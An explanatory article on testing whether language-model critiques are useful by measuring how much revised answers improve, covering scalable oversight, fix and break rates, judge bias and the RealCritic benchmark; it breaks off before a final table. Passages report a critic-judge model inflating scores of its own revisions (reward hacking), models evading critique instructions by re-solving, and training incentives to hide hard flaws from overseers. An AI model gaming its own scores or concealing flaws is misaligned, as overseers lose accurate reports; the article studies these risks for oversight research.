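# Improvement in revised outputs as a test of critique usefulness

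## Judging a critique by the revision it leads to

A critique is a written assessment that points out faults in a piece of work and often suggests how to fix them. One way to test whether a critique is useful is to have someone revise the work using it, then compare the two versions to see whether the work improved. Researchers apply this test mainly to critiques written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The work is typically a solution to a mathematics problem, a piece of code or an essay, but the same test applies to a referee's report on a scientific paper.

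The test has four roles. The author produces the original work, the critic writes a critique of it, and the reviser changes the work after reading the critique. Papers also call the reviser a refiner, actor, solver or editor. The judge scores the original and the revision, and may be a person, an answer key, a set of software tests or another model.

Suppose an author works out 52 − 27 and writes 35. The critic replies that the author took 2 from 7 in the units column instead of 7 from 2, and should borrow a ten. The reviser borrows the ten and writes 25. The judge uses the answer key to score the original 0 and the revision 1. The revision gain, the score of the revised work minus the score of the original, is 1. But the same reviser might have found 25 simply by looking again, in which case the critique added nothing. Some researchers therefore also run a no-critique baseline, in which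 the same reviser makes a second pass on the same work without a critique. The critique effect is the revision gain with the critique minus the gain without it, and it would be zero here if the reviser also found 25 without the critique.

The same model can write the answer, the critique and the revision. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked how many lawns three people can mow together in two hours, if Dennis and Edward each need 48 minutes per lawn and Shawn needs 24. The model first answered nine, counting two lawns each for Dennis and Edward and five for Shawn. When the researchers prompted it to criticise that solution, it objected to rounding 2.5 lawns down to 2, because half-mown lawns count when people work together. It then added the three rates to get one lawn every 12 minutes, or ten lawns in two hours.

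### Why people want critiques from models

Developers train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people grade a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that earn good grades. The method depends on graders noticing mistakes. A grader checking a long program, or a proof outside their field, may reward an answer that only looks right, and the model then learns to produce more such answers. Researchers who work on scalable oversight look for ways to help people supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. Critiques are a simple form of such help, because confirming a flaw that a critic has pointed out is often easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) was an early study of this approach.

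In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in model-written code and had other contractors review it. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example, yet they caught fewer of the planted bugs than the model critics did. The researchers also ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that it had found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell substantially in 6% of cases. The critic had already picked out suspicious answers for the first group, so the gap partly reflects good selection.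 Critiques did not significantly help in one of the harder settings, where contractors had twenty minutes to tell a working solution to a competition programming problem from a broken one.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points appeared in no human review of the same paper, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. In a conference trial, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), respondents praised AI reviews for flagging technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, but also complained of factual errors and misreadings.

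Critiques can help with oversight, and developers also use them to improve a model's answers directly, as in the lawn example. Both uses require knowing which critics give useful critiques.

### Why a critique is hard to score

Critiquing a weak essay or a buggy program has no single right answer, unlike subtraction. Two good critics may pick different faults, explain them at different lengths and propose different remedies. McAleese and colleagues illustrate the problem with two critiques of the same program. The first correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the second has no errors but offers only two minor quibbles. A grader who counts mistakes in the critiques would prefer the second, though a programmer would probably rather have the first.

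The researchers responded by asking for separate ratings of how much a critique covered, whether it caught a known bug and whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks, along with an overall rating. Even so, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug to check against, which ordinary work does not provide. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern among their scientists. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, though much of that agreement would arise by chance because most criticisms were correct. They agreed 59.9% of the time on how significant the criticism was, with three levels to choose from.

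A critique can also be plausible and false. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected expert ratings of short critiques of mostly philosophical arguments. One of the arguments claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

- "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
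- Therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

A critique in the dataset objects that the opening premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, though it sounds decisive, because the premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact about her. Three experts gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4, an AI model from Anthropic, gave it full marks for correctness and 0.9 for strength. Another critique begins with almost the same sentence but then objects to the premise that all her beliefs are true, arguing that anyone who accepts it has already endorsed her moral beliefs. The experts rated that critique between 0.95 and 1. A grader who skims could easily miss the difference. Careful grading is also slow. Cooper and colleagues took about 5 to 15 minutes on average to rate a critique, even when both it and the argument were short.

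False but plausible advice matters because people follow it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions after seeing a model's suggested answers. On a set of questions where the model had low confidence, they adopted its suggestion in 61% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The study didn't test critiques, but a confident false critique seems likely to have a similar effect.

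### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Tang and colleagues use two terms from control theory to classify ways of scoring a critique. Open-loop evaluation scores the critique on its text or verdict alone, while closed-loop evaluation scores it by the quality of the resulting revision.

Several methods are open-loop. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) breaks a critique into small units of information and computes precision and recall, which are roughly how much of what the critic wrote is right and how much of what the critic should have written is there. In *CRITICEVAL*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 grade critiques from 1 to 10 alongside a reference critique that human experts had checked and corrected. With the reference, GPT-4's grades had a correlation of 66 with human grades, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Without it, the correlation fell to 47, against an average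 human level of 79. The automatic grader therefore depends heavily on human work, and the reference is only one of many good critiques someone might have written.

A much cheaper method is to check the verdict. Many critiques end by declaring the work correct or incorrect, and where the right answer is known a computer can mark that declaration. This is how CriticBench, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues published in 2024, scores critiques: a critique with the right verdict counts as good and one with the wrong verdict counts as bad. (An earlier benchmark by Luo and colleagues has the same name.)

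Tang and colleagues checked whether correct verdicts come with good critiques. They had the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write an analysis and a verdict for each of a set of student solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Graduate students in science and engineering then read each critique alongside the problem, the correct solution and the student's attempt. A critique counted as low-quality if the model correctly judged the attempt wrong but its analysis missed the true error, or if it correctly judged the attempt right but its analysis claimed an error in one of the steps.

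| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

The critic gave the right verdict 81.3% of the time, but 26.0% of all critiques combined a right verdict with a poor analysis. So about a third of the critiques that CriticBench would pass (26.0 out of 81.3) were low-quality. In the subtraction example, a critic who says that 35 is wrong because 5 minus 2 is 4 has the right verdict, but a reviser who trusts the explanation will write 45.

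The wrong-verdict column deserves less weight. In that column, the graduate students marked a critique as low-quality only if its analysis contradicted its own verdict. A critique that condemned a correct solution and argued consistently for that mistake would therefore be rated high-quality, so the 14.6% is poor evidence that verdict checking rejects good critiques. The study is also small. Tang and colleagues describe a sample of 100 problems, though their percentages cannot come from exactly 100 critiques; the smallest number that fits them all is 123. Because the study covers one critic model and one kind of problem, the 26.0% suggests only that the gap between verdict and analysis can be large, and the gap may well be different for newer models or other tasks.

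Scoring the revised answer would expose the critic who led the reviser to the wrong answer of 45. *RealCritic* scores critiques by the share of problems answered correctly after critique and correction. This method doesn't require a reference critique or an agreed definition of a good critique, and the judge doesn't have to read the critique. It requires only a way to score the revised work. Mathematics problems have answer keys and code has tests, but essays need a human or model grader, which brings back some of the difficulties of judging critiques directly.

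Researchers now often use closed-loop tests alongside open-loop ones. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares critiques with references but also includes a revision test, on the grounds that comparison with a reference does not fully capture whether a reader can act on a critique. The revision test covers mathematics, code and general requests. It measures how much a procedure of sampling several answers, selecting among them and editing improves on answering directly. The critique is only one part of this procedure, so the gain cannot be attributed to the critique alone.

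This test fits the oversight motive poorly, because people most want critiques for work they cannot score reliably, and the test is cleanest where the correct answer is already known. McAleese and colleagues would ideally have compared the quality of models trained with and without critique assistance for the human graders. They judged that too expensive and counted caught bugs instead, assuming that catching more bugs leads to better training. Most revision tests rely on a similar assumption, that critics who help on checkable problems will also help on other problems.

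The change in score also depends on more than the quality of the critique. A skilled reviser may improve the work without any help, which is why *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) includes a no-critique baseline. A weak reviser may be unable to use good advice. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), larger critics wrote better-rated critiques but improved the revisions little on average, whereas larger revisers followed the critiques more closely and gained more from them. Revisers can ignore a critique or apply it too broadly, and Tang and colleagues warn that a model may skip the criticism and solve the problem again from scratch. Revision can also make an answer worse, as it did in about 4% to 27% of comparisons in *CriticGen* (2026), depending on the model. A critic may also correctly identify a fault that the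 score does not measure, such as a muddled step on the way to a correct answer, and even fixing it completely will not raise the score.

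## What a revision gain can and cannot show, in theory

Let s₀ be the score of the original work, s₁ the score after a reviser has changed it with the critique in hand, and s₂ the score after the same reviser makes a second pass without one. Then:

- revision gain = s₁ − s₀
- critique effect = (s₁ − s₀) − (s₂ − s₀) = s₁ − s₂

The revision gain includes the effect of changes the reviser would have made anyway, so only the critique effect measures what the critique contributed. The original score cancels out of the critique effect, which leaves a comparison between two revisions of the same work, one made with the critique and one without. Language models revise differently from run to run, so in practice each score has to be an average over many pieces of work.

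The critique's share of the gain can be small or large. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, a model revised its own writing using critiques from a much larger model and gained 1.49 points on a starting score of 72.33. It gained 0.97 points without a critique, so the critique added only 0.52. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports a much larger share in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Late in training, the model's reward rose by 7.54 when it retried a task with a critique and by 0.23 when it retried without one. The 0.23 baseline comes from a fresh attempt, not a revision, so the difference of 7.31 may include some benefit from revising the first attempt.

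### Accuracy after revision

Where the judge marks each answer right or wrong, the gain splits into fixes and breakages. Let p be the share of answers that start out right. The reviser breaks a share b of these, the break rate, so p(1 − b) stay right. The other 1 − p start out wrong, and the reviser fixes a share f of them, the fix rate, which adds (1 − p)f. So:

accuracy after revision = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

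Subtracting p gives the revision gain, (1 − p)f − pb. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived this formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique* for models that reconsider their own answers. Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that it is an accounting identity. It holds exactly for any set of answers that the judge marks by the same rule before and after revision, regardless of how the reviser works.

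With critiques from a hypothetical critic, a reviser has f = 0.50 and b = 0.10. Without them, the same reviser has f = 0.30 and b = 0.05. The critiques lead the reviser to fix more wrong answers, but also to abandon more right ones.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers start out right. With critiques, the reviser keeps 54 of them right and fixes 20 of the other 40, ending with 74. In a plain second pass, it keeps 57 and fixes 12, ending with 69. The revision gain is 14, but the critique effect is only 5. If 90 answers start out right and the reviser keeps and fixes answers at the same rates, it ends with 81 + 5 = 86 with critiques and 85.5 + 3 = 88.5 in a plain second pass. The critique effect is then −2.5, so the critiques do harm even though neither the critic nor the reviser has changed.

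| Right at the start | After revision with critiques | After a plain second pass | Revision gain | Critique effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 74 | 69 | +14 | +5 |
| 82 | 82.8 | 83.3 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| 90 | 86 | 88.5 | −4 | −2.5 |

In the middle row, accuracy rises after revision with the critiques, but it would have risen more without them. A researcher who looked only at the revision gain would credit the critic with an improvement that the critiques made smaller.

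Revision raises accuracy only if f is greater than b × p/(1 − p). As Reitich points out, the multiplier p/(1 − p) rises from 3 when 75% of answers start out right to 19 when 95% do. At 95%, even a reviser that fixes every wrong answer lowers accuracy if it breaks more than one right answer in 19. This helps explain why, in Yang and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% although it broke only 3.2% of its right answers, while Llama3-8B-Instruct's rose from 71.0% to 78.1% although it broke 8.3%.

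The two rates also tend to move together. When Yang and colleagues prompted the Llama model to look for errors instead of asking it the question again, its average fix rate over three benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but its break rate rose from 9.1% to 32.2%. By the formula, the error-finding prompt produces a larger gain than re-asking only if fewer than about 46% of the answers start out right. A critic that leads a reviser to change more answers could therefore look good on a hard benchmark and bad on an easy one.

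The table assumes that f and b stay the same as p changes, which may be wrong. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. A model can often repair a calculation by checking it, whereas a badly set-up problem needs rethinking. If that holds generally, f falls as p rises, and the invented critic would do even worse at 90 than the table shows. But the comparison covers only a few models.

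A revision gain also depends on the mix of tasks. Reitich had one model re-solve arithmetic problems after reading another model's solution, and used the measured fix and break rates to predict its accuracy on new problems. The predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the new problems had the same mix of complexity as the old ones, and by 7.1 points when the new problems were all at a single level of complexity. Rates measured on one benchmark may therefore predict accuracy on another poorly.

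Many studies publish only total accuracy before and after revision, which is not enough to calculate how often revision fixes wrong answers or breaks right ones. Reitich reworks a published result in which GPT-4's score fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revision. The model may have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken 17. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to record whether each answer was right before and after revision.

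Repeated revision can change the verdict again. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if f and b are constant from round to round, accuracy approaches f/(f + b) whatever its starting value. The predicted curves fitted five rounds of self-correction well, but the paper did not test outside critics. The limit is 83.3% with the invented critic and 85.7% without critiques. Starting from 60 right answers, revision with the critic gives five more right answers than revision without critiques after one round, but fewer by the sixth.

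### From naming a flaw to fixing it

A critique causes a fix when it names a real flaw, the reviser acts on it and the edit succeeds. The chance of a fix is the product of these three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it.

Imagine a thorough critic that names a real flaw in 80% of wrong answers. Its advice is demanding, so the reviser acts on only half of it, and half of those edits succeed. The critic causes fixes in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20 of the wrong answers. A more modest critic names a real flaw in only 50% of them, but the reviser acts on 90% of its advice and 90% of the edits succeed, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The modest critic misses more flaws and causes twice as many fixes, because its advice is easier to carry out. (These numbers are invented too. The product also isn't the critique effect, since the modest critic may be naming slips that the reviser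 would have caught anyway.)

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* includes an example of this pattern, in which an 8-billion-parameter model revised the same martial-arts story using critiques from two different critics. The smaller critic asked for local changes, such as adding a rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the reviser made most of them. The larger critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue, and the reviser adopted only isolated pieces. A model judge that read the critiques alone scored the larger critic's higher, at 9.00 out of 10 against 8.33, but it scored the reviser's uptake at only 3.50 for the larger critic and 8.75 for the smaller. The researchers call this a "reachability gap". They picked such cases deliberately, and on average the larger critics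 still led to slightly bigger gains than the smaller ones.

If the goal is better work from this particular reviser, the modest critic deserves to win. But the ranking depends on the reviser as well as the critic. With a reviser that acts on 90% of any advice and succeeds with 90% of its edits, the thorough critic wins by 0.648 to 0.405. The test misleads when people treat a ranking made with one reviser as a measure of how well the critics understand the work. It could also do damage in training, because rewarding a critic for a weak reviser's gains gives it an incentive to pass over difficult flaws, which may be the ones a human overseer most needs to hear about.

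### When a sound critique yields no gain

A revision cannot raise the score of an answer that already has full marks. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* notes that a model has no chance of improving a perfect answer. A correct answer with a muddled derivation also has no higher score to reach if the judge checks only the final answer. In both cases, a critique can change the score only by leading the reviser to introduce an error.

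A gain of zero is ambiguous, because a critic gets it both for correctly approving a good answer and for approving a bad answer that the reviser then leaves alone. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a weak reviewer model that restated a faulty solution in polished language and endorsed its answer of 6, when the correct answer was 133. *RINI* (2026), which deals with repairing research proposals, avoids this ambiguity by using separate labels for originals that were already acceptable, problems the revision left in place, revisions that made the proposal worse, and texts the judge could not assess.

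Other flaws are real, but rewriting can't fix them. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, classes a flaw as critical if it calls for new experiments, a revised proof or a change to the paper's core claims, and as minor if editing the text would fix it. A reviser who has only the manuscript can add a missing citation but can't run new experiments, so in a revision test, a critic who asks for the citation could beat one who has noticed that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. The honest response to the second critic might be to withdraw the claim, which some judges would score as a loss.

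Even when a flaw can be fixed, a particular reviser may be unable to fix it because the edit is too hard or the reviser lacks information. In another case from *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, a critic asked for recent named studies in a report on quantum computing. The reviser, which had no sources to consult, added names but made poorly grounded claims about the citations.

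Finally, the reviser may make a real improvement that the judge doesn't notice. A grader who can't follow a proof will give the same mark before and after someone closes a gap in it.

In all these cases the critique may still help a person deciding whether to trust the work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* counts a critique as helpful if it points out a legitimate shortcoming, whether or not anyone then repairs it. In one of its experiments, people looked for faults in model-written summaries and rated them from 1 to 7. Without critiques, they found faults in 54% of the summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6. With model-written critiques, they found faults in 78% and the average fell to 4.9. Nobody revised the summaries, so a revision test could not have measured this effect.

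Lower ratings don't prove better judgement, because the critiques might have persuaded people of false faults. The researchers checked this with summaries into which the writers had deliberately put a misleading flaw. People found that flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers judged about the same share of the reported faults valid in both groups (71% and 73%), so the extra faults were no more likely to be false. An editor or a safety reviewer may find it more useful to learn that a piece of work has an unfixable flaw than to get any number of successful edits, because the flaw is a reason to reject the work.

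### When a poor critique yields a gain

A poor critique is most easily credited with a gain when a good reviser ignores it and improves the work anyway. Subtracting the no-critique baseline corrects for this, but not for gains from a critique that prompts a useful second attempt for the wrong reasons. For example, a correct verdict with a nonsensical explanation can lead the reviser to solve the problem again from scratch.

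*Critique-GRPO* (2025) suggests that a critique can help while containing very little. The researchers took problems that their trained models had failed on all four attempts and gave the models critiques that indicated only whether the answer was correct. Some of the revisions succeeded. A fifth attempt will sometimes succeed by luck, but the verdict can also help, because a reviser told that an answer is wrong can abandon it. When the verdict does help, the critic deserves credit for it but not for any analysis that came with it.

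A critic can also solve the problem itself and give the reviser the answer to copy. The critique effect is then large and real, but it measures the critic's skill at solving problems more than its skill at finding faults. Some critiques may help only because they prompt the reviser to try harder, whatever they say. For this reason, İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, requires feedback to beat both no feedback and a placebo critique of the same form.

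### How the judge's taste enters the score

When the judge is a model, a revision can also gain by suiting the judge's taste. Take length, and suppose for simplicity that the judge's score is the true quality q plus a bonus of k for each extra word. With L₁ for the length of the revision made with the critique and L₂ for the length of the one made without:

measured critique effect = (q₁ − q₂) + k(L₁ − L₂)

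The baseline cancels the bias only if the two revisions are equally long, and often they won't be. Most of the model-written critiques in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* pointed out missing content, and a reviser who follows such advice will usually write more. A critic could therefore get a positive effect by asking for more detail everywhere, even where it adds nothing.

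Several studies suggest that k is above zero for many model judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with higher scores and better ranks. That alone doesn't show bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, as *JudgmentBench* (2026) cautions. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) offers better evidence from pairs of answers that human annotators rated as ties. When the model judges preferred one answer in these pairs, they picked the longer one 68.7% of the time.

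*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality more directly, by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. Three of the judges it describes preferred the padded versions, while a Claude model slightly preferred the originals. All of them usually preferred complete answers to truncated ones. Length bias therefore depends on the judge, and researchers can measure it before using a judge to score revisions.

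Correcting for length can penalize revisions that needed to be longer. *XtraGPT* (2025), a study of revising academic papers, compares systems using a length-adjusted win rate. If a critic rightly points out that a paper never describes its method, the reviser has to add text, and the adjustment may understate a real improvement.

Judges may also favour text from particular models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges rated text from their own model families too highly, even after controlling for length. If a person wrote the original and a model from the judge's family revised it, the revision gain may partly reflect this preference. The baseline should remove most of that effect, because the same model makes both revisions. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* also tended to favour whichever answer they saw first, so a researcher comparing an original with its revision should show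 each pair in both orders.

The risk is greater when the critic is also the judge, because the revision follows the critic's preferences and is then scored by those same preferences. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this with 23 personal essays from college applications. GPT-3.5 acted as both critic and reviser for five rounds, and the critic scored the essay in each round. Its scores rose well above those of human graders using the same rubric, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. Another instance of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones.

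The gap between critic and human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the critic and reviser saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and both models are now old, so its size in current models is uncertain. Whatever its size, an easy remedy is to have a separate judge score the original and the revision without seeing the critique.

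## Benchmarks that score critiques by the corrected answer

If every problem has an answer key, a computer can mark the work before and after revision without relying on a judge's opinion. Tang and colleagues built RealCritic, released in January 2025, from such problems. It has 2,093 items, each with a question and a worked solution. Five of its eight datasets are mathematical: GSM8K, MATH, College Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, which range from school word problems to olympiad questions. The other three are multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge (school science), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams). The supplied solution is wrong in 1,049 items and right in 1,044.

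The solutions came from a pool of open models, the largest with about 72 billion parameters. The researchers discarded any question that every model answered correctly. For wrong solutions, they preferred the strongest model that had failed, because weak models' solutions often contain little to critique. For example, when asked for the chance of fewer than two heads in three coin flips, a very small model answers 1/6 without justification. A much larger one lists the outcomes, wrongly includes those with exactly two heads, and gets 7/8 instead of 1/2. For right solutions, the researchers preferred the weakest model that had succeeded, since its steps were more likely to be muddled.

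The model under test receives the question, the solution and a single prompt with instructions to check each step, stop at the first error, explain it and give the step number. The model must then copy the steps before the error and continue from there to a new final answer. If it finds no error, it repeats the original answer. The critique and the correction therefore appear in one output, and the benchmark scores only the final answer.

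Tang and colleagues ran this test in three modes. In the first, the model critiques an answer it has just written. In the second, it critiques the supplied solutions, and the third adds further rounds to either of these. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the eight datasets. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Model | Direct answer | After critiquing its own answer | Change | After critiquing supplied solutions | Change from 50% |
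|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | −4.3 | 55.8 | +5.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | −1.8 | 61.0 | +11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | −5.1 | 58.7 | +8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | −2.9 | 57.2 | +7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | −4.6 | 55.1 | +5.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | +3.3 | 65.6 | +15.6 |

### Models correcting their own answers

Five of the six models did worse after critiquing their own answers. The exception was o1-mini, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it replies. Tang and colleagues take this difference as a sign that reasoning models are better critics.

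That conclusion rests heavily on two datasets. On ARC, o1-mini rose from 68.1% to 87.5%, and on College Math from 20.1% to 44.1%. But its direct scores look suspiciously low. The other five models scored between 86.7% and 94.3% on ARC and between 40.1% and 46.2% on College Math, and it would be odd for o1-mini to be so much worse at school science. More likely, it often gave its first answer in a form the marking program couldn't read, and the critique prompt's stricter format fixed this. Without those two datasets, o1-mini's average change would be −2.9 points, much like the other models'.

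The largest losses came on GPQA and MMLU-STEM, where every model lost accuracy, by 1.0 to 23.1 points on GPQA and by 9.2 to 35.6 points on MMLU-STEM. Tang and colleagues suggest that self-critique is harder in specialised fields that need deep expertise. This explanation fits MMLU-STEM poorly, because the models answered 60% to 86% of those questions correctly at the first attempt. They got fewer than half of the College Math questions right, yet critique hardly changed their College Math scores, except for o1-mini's. The prompt may also contribute to the losses, since it describes every item as a math problem with a student solution.

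Tang and colleagues also report how many answers the models fixed and broke, but as shares of all answers, whereas fix and break rates are shares of the answers that were initially wrong and initially right. On ARC, o1-mini fixed 68 of its 263 answers (25.85%). It had got 84 wrong, so its fix rate was 81%. It also broke 17 of the 179 answers it had got right, a break rate of 9.5%. The other models typically fixed less than 5% of all answers. About 39% of their answers were initially wrong, so they typically fixed at most about one wrong answer in eight. They often broke more than 10% of all answers, mostly on GPQA and MMLU-STEM, judging by the net changes.

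RealCritic's self-critique results might have been different with another way of prompting for self-criticism. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compares several procedures on DeepSeek-V3. With Self-Refine, in which the model writes feedback on its answer and then revises, accuracy changed by between −0.57 and +19.78 points across six datasets. With a version of Reflexion, in which the model reflects on its attempt and tries again, accuracy fell on all six, by up to 25.19 points. Since the model was the same in both cases, RealCritic's figures for self-critique reflect the particular prompt used as well as the model.

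### Models correcting supplied solutions

When they critiqued the supplied solutions, all six models improved on the initial 50% accuracy, by an average of 5.1 to 15.6 points. The gains varied widely around these averages. On ARC and GSM8K, the models fixed 60% to 90% of the wrong solutions, equivalent to 30% to 45% of all items.

On GPQA and MMLU-STEM, the six critics broke right solutions on 15% to 30% of all items. Half the solutions started out right, so the break rates were 30% to 60%. A critic that approved every solution would have scored 50%. All six scored below that on GPQA, by 5.3 to 23.2 points, and four did on MMLU-STEM.

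Three of the models also took a version of the test in which every supplied solution was wrong, so their scores are simply fix rates. LLaMA fixed 41.5% on average, Qwen2.5-72B 39.7% and Qwen2.5-Math 37.5%. If they fixed wrong solutions at the same rates in the main test, the accuracy formula implies that they broke about 30%, 25% and 20% of the right ones. With those rates, revision would stop raising accuracy once somewhere between 58% and 65% of the solutions started out right. RealCritic's even split between right and wrong is therefore generous to critics. (The two tests use different sets of wrong solutions, so these estimates are rough.)

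In later rounds, the follow-up prompt asks whether the model is sure its critique is correct, and tells it not to copy the previous critique and to reanalyze sincerely. LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen2.5-Math declined steadily from round to round, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed level. GPT-4o improved at first on supplied solutions but declined on its own solutions. Only o1-mini kept a strong gain throughout. These trends are hard to interpret because the prompt nudges models to change their minds whether they were right or wrong the first time. The declines may reflect giving way under pressure as much as critiquing skill.

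### Approving everything or solving from scratch

In RealCritic, the same model writes the critique and the revision, so the score combines skill at finding errors with skill at fixing them. A model that locates an error precisely but can't finish the problem gets no credit, and a good solver can make up for a poor critique. In the all-wrong test, the three models repaired 74% to 85% of the wrong GSM8K solutions but only 18% to 20% of the harder OlympiadBench ones. The score doesn't show whether errors in olympiad solutions are harder to find or the problems are just harder to solve.

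A model might also skip the critique and solve the problem again. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing models to copy the steps before the error. They also designed a check that uses another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to detect two kinds of evasion: solving the problem first and adding a critique afterwards, and pointing out an error but then avoiding it with an unrelated solution. Expert annotators found that 98 of 100 sampled critiques followed the rules, so the researchers left the check out of the regular evaluation.

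The check examines what the model writes, and a model can work out the answer some other way and then write a well-formed critique. This matters most for models like o1-mini, which does much of its reasoning before the visible reply. Even in the visible text, a repair can be hard to tell from a new solution. In the lawn-mowing example, the smallest repair would restore the half-lawns that the first answer rounded away and add 2.5 + 2.5 + 5 to get 10. The model instead dropped the individual counts and computed a combined rate, a different method that also gives 10.

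A comparison with direct answers gives a better idea of how much the critiques contributed. Without critiquing anything, a model could approve every solution, which scores 50%, or ignore the solutions and answer the questions directly. Four of the six models would have scored higher on average by ignoring the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, answered 67.6% correctly on its own but only 58.7% when it had a solution to critique. The other two models, Mistral and o1-mini, beat their direct scores by 2.1 and 6.3 points, though o1-mini's direct score may be too low for the reason given above.

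Critique and correction beat both simple strategies in only ten of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, and o1-mini accounts for five of the ten. On College Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, every model scored higher with the supplied solutions than without them. The models answered fewer than half the questions in these datasets correctly, so they could have gained without any critique, by accepting every solution. GPT-4o rose from 41.6% to 49.8% on College Math, and approving everything would also have given it 49.8%.

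These figures also suggest that most models did not simply solve the problems again, since their scores should then have stayed close to their direct scores. Qwen2.5-Math answered 94.3% of the ARC questions correctly on its own but only 72.6% when it had a solution to critique, so the supplied solutions seem to have misled it. The benchmark lacks a baseline in which models revise the solutions without critiquing them. Without one, the gains over 50% measure the effect of revision as a whole, and the effect of the critique itself could be much smaller or even negative.

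### Earlier tests with a separate critic

Two older papers contain small revision tests that avoid part of this problem by keeping the reviser fixed and changing the source of the critique. The models are long out of date, but the designs are still instructive.

Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIQUELLM*, had ChatGPT answer questions from AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of general requests. ChatGPT itself, GPT-4 and CritiqueLLM, a six-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4's critiques, then each critiqued the answers. ChatGPT revised its answers using each set of critiques, and GPT-4 scored the results against reference answers. The original answers averaged 6.385 out of 10. Revising with ChatGPT's own critiques lowered the average to 6.300, while GPT-4's critiques raised it to 6.545 and CritiqueLLM's to 6.530.

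The test included no revision without a critique, so it can't show how much any critic added. It can still rank the three critics, because the reviser and original answers were the same for each, and so the missing baseline would be too. A more serious weakness is that GPT-4 was both a critic and the judge, and had also supplied the critiques used to train CritiqueLLM. Both winning critics may have steered ChatGPT towards answers that matched GPT-4's preferences.

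The averages also hide losses on reasoning tasks. GPT-4's critiques lowered the score for logical reasoning from 5.318 to 4.455, a bigger fall than either of the other critics caused. CritiqueLLM's critiques lowered the scores for logic, mathematics and advanced Chinese comprehension. Ke and colleagues read the failures and found that their critic had misjudged the reasoning in the answers and misled the reviser. They also found it hard to choose a reviser, because strong models leave little to improve, while weak models leave plenty but follow instructions poorly.

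Lan and colleagues asked whether critiques with higher ratings lead to better corrections. Two models revised the same faulty answers using feedback from three sources. The table shows the percentage of revised answers that were correct in mathematics and code.

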